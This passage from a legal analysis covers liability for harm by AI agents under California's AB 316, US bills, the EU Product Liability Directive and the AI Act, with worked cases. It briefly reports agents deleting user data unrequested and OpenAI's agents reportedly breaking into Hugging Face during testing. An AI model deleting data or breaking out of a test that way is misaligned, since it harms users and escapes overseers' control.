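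TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a better objection. They worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how the AI behaved, even if it helped show who caused the harm. Amendments in September 2025 dealt with this, and the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes them as a clarification. The final law lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

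The ban barely affects the dispute among an agent's suppliers. In a claim over the deleted orders, neither the bookshop nor Anthropic could argue that the agent had acted on its own. But the shop could still blame the model, Anthropic could blame the shop's token, and both could blame Cursor for running the command. Amazon could also still argue, as it did after the Kiro outage, that an engineer had overly broad permissions. A host such as Railway might fall outside the ban, since it arguably hasn't developed, modified or used the customer's agent.

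The exception for foreseeability could also weaken the ban. In May 2025, the Assembly committee expected the bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. After the amendments, a model provider can't claim that its model acted autonomously, but it can present evidence that nobody could have predicted what the model did. Courts will have to separate these arguments, which may rest on the same facts. The distinction is still useful because a defendant that relies on foreseeability has to discuss what it knew and which tests it ran.

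### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Of these, the SAFE AI Act bears most directly on compensation. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. On 4 December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

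Under such a rule, the bookshop's customers would not have to prove that a model provider was careless, if the final text covered their kind of loss. The shop might benefit less, because it is the provider's customer and may not count as a third party. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when the deployer contributed to the harm. If the developer always paid in full, a shop would have less reason to limit what its agent's access tokens permit. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its ban on the autonomy defence.

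## European law: the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes software a product under EU law. It allows a person harmed by a defective product to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

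The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old rules cover only products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. An agent launched before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

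The directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden will miss the deadline because the proposed starting date for its law is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

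These delays matter because a person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has written it into national law. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. For some months, a consumer in Vienna may therefore have a weaker claim over the same agent than a consumer in Budapest.

### Whose product is it?

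The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) adds in its recitals, the explanations that precede the articles, that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information alone, such as an e-book or source code, is not a product.

A component can be intangible. It can also be a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, if the product's maker supplied the service or agreed to its inclusion. A model that an agent reaches over the internet would probably qualify as either an intangible component or such a service.

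A host's storage is a component if the agent's manufacturer builds it into the product. It probably isn't one if customers connect their own account with a host they chose, because a manufacturer doesn't agree to a connection just by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands.

The directive does not make a company liable merely for deploying an agent. If the bookshop buys a finished agent and the agent destroys a customer's files, the customer can't claim against the shop under the directive, but may still have a claim under contract or ordinary negligence law. If the shop sells the agent under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer and can be liable under the directive. A manufacturer is also anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a shop that assembles its own agent from a model and a library may be liable for it.

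Januschewsky, who builds apps with Claude Code, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act for small firms that make software. Such a firm is the manufacturer of its app even if a model wrote all the code. The coding agent is a tool for making the app, not part of it, so the agent's supplier probably isn't a component manufacturer.

Many suppliers of agents are American. The injured person can sue them, and also the company that imported the product into the EU or the manufacturer's authorised representative there. If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within one month.

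### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, which other products they will use with it, and whether it can keep learning after its sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Much as in California, the manufacturer therefore can't use a model's unpredictability as a defence.

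Warnings protect a manufacturer less under the Directive than in an American failure-to-warn claim, because no warning can make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes ordinary lapses of concentration, so a manufacturer whose only safeguard is a confirmation box would have to expect some people to click "yes" without reading it.

Under one defence that could matter for AI, manufacturers are not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. That would be hard to argue for prompt injection or unrequested deletions, which are both well documented. Member states may also remove the defence. Finland's draft law doesn't include it, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

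### Proving a defect without finding the broken part

Researchers often disagree about which component caused an agent's failure, even when they have full logs, and consumers usually have none. The directive helps consumers in two ways.

The first is disclosure. Once claimants have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and can protect trade secrets. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to compile information it already has into a new document, such as a list of every tool call the agent made that day. Covington reports that Denmark's draft law expressly allows courts to order this, while Finland's would let them control only how a defendant presents existing evidence.

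The second is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can rebut.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
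| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that deletes photographs when asked to sort them seems fairly close to this. An agent that deletes the wrong one of two similar folders after an ambiguous request is less similar, and the claimant might need the last presumption instead.

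That presumption could be the most important for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. They only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The standard may vary between countries. Reed Smith finds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties".

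Claimants who sue the maker of the whole agent don't need to know whether the model, a software library or another part failed, because the maker is liable for defects in any component that it integrated or agreed to. To win against the model provider as well, claimants have to show that the model itself was defective and made the agent defective, though a presumption may help them.

The directive's disclosure duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, while national law governs requests for evidence from third parties. This creates a gap when several companies hold the records. If the model provider has the only record of which server answered a request, the claimant may need to sue the provider to get it, so claimants have a reason to name every supplier from the start.

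### Updates, open source and contracts

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Software makers lose this defence while they control the product, which includes being able to update it. They are liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. The directive doesn't itself require updates, but a maker that leaves a known vulnerability unfixed has to pay for the damage it causes.

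If users carelessly fail to install an update that would have prevented the damage, the court can reduce or refuse their compensation. But a thief's involvement doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a vulnerability that made its product defective. In Anglo-American law, by contrast, a later, deliberate act by someone else can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Supply is commercial if the maker charges for the software or requires personal data for anything other than improving its security or compatibility. LangChain's position is less clear, because it gives its library away but also sells a hosted service. A court would have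 to decide whether the free library is part of that business.

Suppliers can't use a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. The liability caps in the bookshop's contracts would have no effect against a consumer with a valid claim, and neither would the clause in LangChain's licence that excludes all liability.

Companies can still agree on how to divide the cost among themselves. For example, a small software maker may get its customer to promise not to seek reimbursement for a defective component. According to Covington, Germany's and Slovakia's draft laws left out the rule allowing such promises. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because contract law already allows them.

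### One family's photographs

Suppose Marta, a teacher in Budapest, buys an agent in January 2027 to sort and back up the files on her home computer. A small Hungarian company built the agent from an American company's model, an open-source orchestration library and a cloud storage service, and launched it that month under its own name. The agent mistakes 15 years of family photographs for duplicates and deletes them and her lesson plans from both the computer and the cloud.

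| Company | Can Marta sue it under the directive? | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the agent | Yes, for a defect in the agent or any of the three parts | The agent was as safe as people could expect |
| Model provider | Yes, if a defect in the model made the agent defective | The agent's design caused the problem, not the model |
| Maker of the library | Yes, on the same condition, if it supplied the library commercially | The same, or that it supplied the library non-commercially |
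| Storage company | Yes, if its service was part of the agent and was defective | It correctly carried out a valid instruction |

The storage company's position is much like Railway's in the PocketOS incident. It received a valid command, so Marta would have to show that people are entitled to expect a storage service to delay or reverse deletions.

Suppose a specialist can recover the photographs on Marta's hard drive for €3,000 and the lesson plans for €1,000. Marta can claim only the €3,000, because the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. If she could download the photographs for free from another backup, she would have no material loss to claim. If nobody could recover them, her loss would be mainly sentimental, and national law would determine whether she could get anything for it, so she could receive less for a permanent loss than for one a specialist could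 repair.

If the court finds the agent's maker and the model provider both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so Marta can collect the whole €3,000 from either. If she collects it from the agent's maker, the maker can seek a contribution from the model provider under national law. That contribution would be €2,000 if a court assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the model provider. But if the maker's contract with the provider validly caps such claims at a year's fees of €600, the maker recovers €600 and bears the other €2,400, while Marta still receives the full €3,000.

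### A hotel's booking database

Now suppose the same agent deletes the booking database of a company that runs a small hotel, which loses €80,000. The company can't claim any of this under the directive, for several independent reasons:

- Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can be injured persons under the directive, and a company isn't one.
- If the owner ran the hotel as an individual, the bookings would still be professional data. According to the recitals, this exclusion applies even to data that someone uses only partly for work.
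- Lost income can be recovered only when it follows from a kind of damage the directive covers, and neither professional data nor purely financial loss is covered.

The guests would also have no claim under the Directive. They are natural persons, but the database isn't their private data, and the cost of finding another room is a financial loss. An insurer that compensates the hotel can't claim either, since it can take over only a claim that an injured person already had.

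The rule for data is stricter than the one for physical property. If a defective agent destroyed a laptop that a freelance designer used for both work and private life, the designer could claim for the laptop, but not for files used for both purposes. The European Parliament and Council justify the stricter rule by citing the risk of too many lawsuits. That concern is understandable, but the rule excludes the most typical loss from a coding agent.

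ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for agents that handle money. It contrasts the directive's protection against physical harm with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The hotel, like PocketOS, must therefore rely on its contracts and national negligence law.

### The dispute over joint liability

Joint and several liability matters most when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose an agent destroys the files of 10,000 consumers, who lose €2,000 each, €20 million in total. A court finds both the agent's maker and the model provider liable, and attributes 80 per cent of the responsibility to the maker. The maker goes bankrupt and pays nothing. Under joint and several liability, the model provider pays the whole €20 million. If each company were liable only for its own share, the consumers would receive €4 million, or €400 each.

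Critics object that the model provider pays five times its share because another company was careless and can't pay. Claimants will tend to sue the richest supplier instead of the one most at fault. The agent's maker has less reason to buy insurance if it knows someone else will compensate its customers. Large suppliers may respond by charging small customers more or refusing to deal with them, which would make it harder for new companies to build agents. Many American states have limited joint liability because of similar objections.

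Supporters reply that somebody has to cover the €16 million the maker can't pay, and the consumers did nothing wrong. The model provider could have checked its customer's finances or required insurance, but the consumers probably didn't know that the two companies did business together. Joint liability also spares consumers from proving each company's percentage, which even experts with complete logs can't measure reliably. And the model provider pays only if its own product was defective, so suppliers of sound components don't have to insure everyone who uses them.

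The objection about small companies seems the most serious, since a model provider can't investigate every customer. But the directive covers only injuries to people and damage to their property and private data. Businesses that chose their suppliers and negotiated the risk can't claim under it, and dividing the loss by shares would be easiest to justify for them. A rule giving each component one accountable party, like CoSAI's, could still help the companies divide the loss among themselves after the consumers have been paid.

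### How the AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to prevent harm. Regulators can fine a company that neglects its duties, but the fine doesn't go to the victims. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing, and AI safety components in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that tidies a shop's database usually isn't high-risk, even if it can delete large amounts of data.

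| Role | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of its training data |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage its risks, build in logging and human oversight, write instructions, and assess the system before selling it |
| Supplier of a component for a high-risk system | Agree in writing what information, access and help the system's provider will get |
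| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is effective. All four are assigned within the provider, so they don't help decide whether the provider or a deployer is responsible for a failure.

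Suppliers of free and open-source components don't have to sign a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a recruitment agent with an open-source library may therefore have to work out the library's weaknesses without help.

Article 25 lets a deployer become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the second row of the table. This happens in three situations:

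- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the bookshop has a general office agent and starts using it to rank job applicants. If the agent's maker hadn't intended it for recruitment, the shop has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a risk management system and technical documentation for software it can't inspect. The original provider must normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A single sentence to that effect is enough, though the shop's employees may never read it.

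The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start mainly in August 2026, but that year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The postponement also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm. The recitals say this includes failing to build in logging that the law requires. Until the high-risk duties apply, injured people can't rely on a breach of them for this presumption. Those duties won't cover an ordinary coding agent even after they take effect, so people harmed by one still won't be able to rely on them.

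### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove that someone's carelessness had caused harm through an AI system. It would have covered companies as well as people, and any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination.

The withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants in two ways. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI's harmful output, if this was reasonably likely. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault itself and show that the output caused their damage.

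The hotel might have benefited from the presumption, for instance by showing that a supplier had broken a legal duty meant to prevent such losses. But it probably couldn't have used the disclosure rule, because its agent wasn't high-risk. The proposal also didn't change the rules on contract claims, so the hotel would still have faced the caps it had accepted. A rejected job applicant would have gained more, since recruitment systems are high-risk and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover discrimination.

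The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that Europe already had a full set of rules in the Act and didn't need more.

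Van Sparrentak's comparison is a better argument for the Product Liability Directive, which already treats software as a product, like a charger, than for a second law. Kokalari's reply also has a weakness, because the AI Act does not provide compensation for victims. Harm that neither law covers is a stronger argument for new legislation.

One example is harm during testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for an agent before its commercial release. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. A manufacturer isn't liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so the directive may not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory test.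 Van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development. Unless that law also protected companies, a victim such as Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness under national law.
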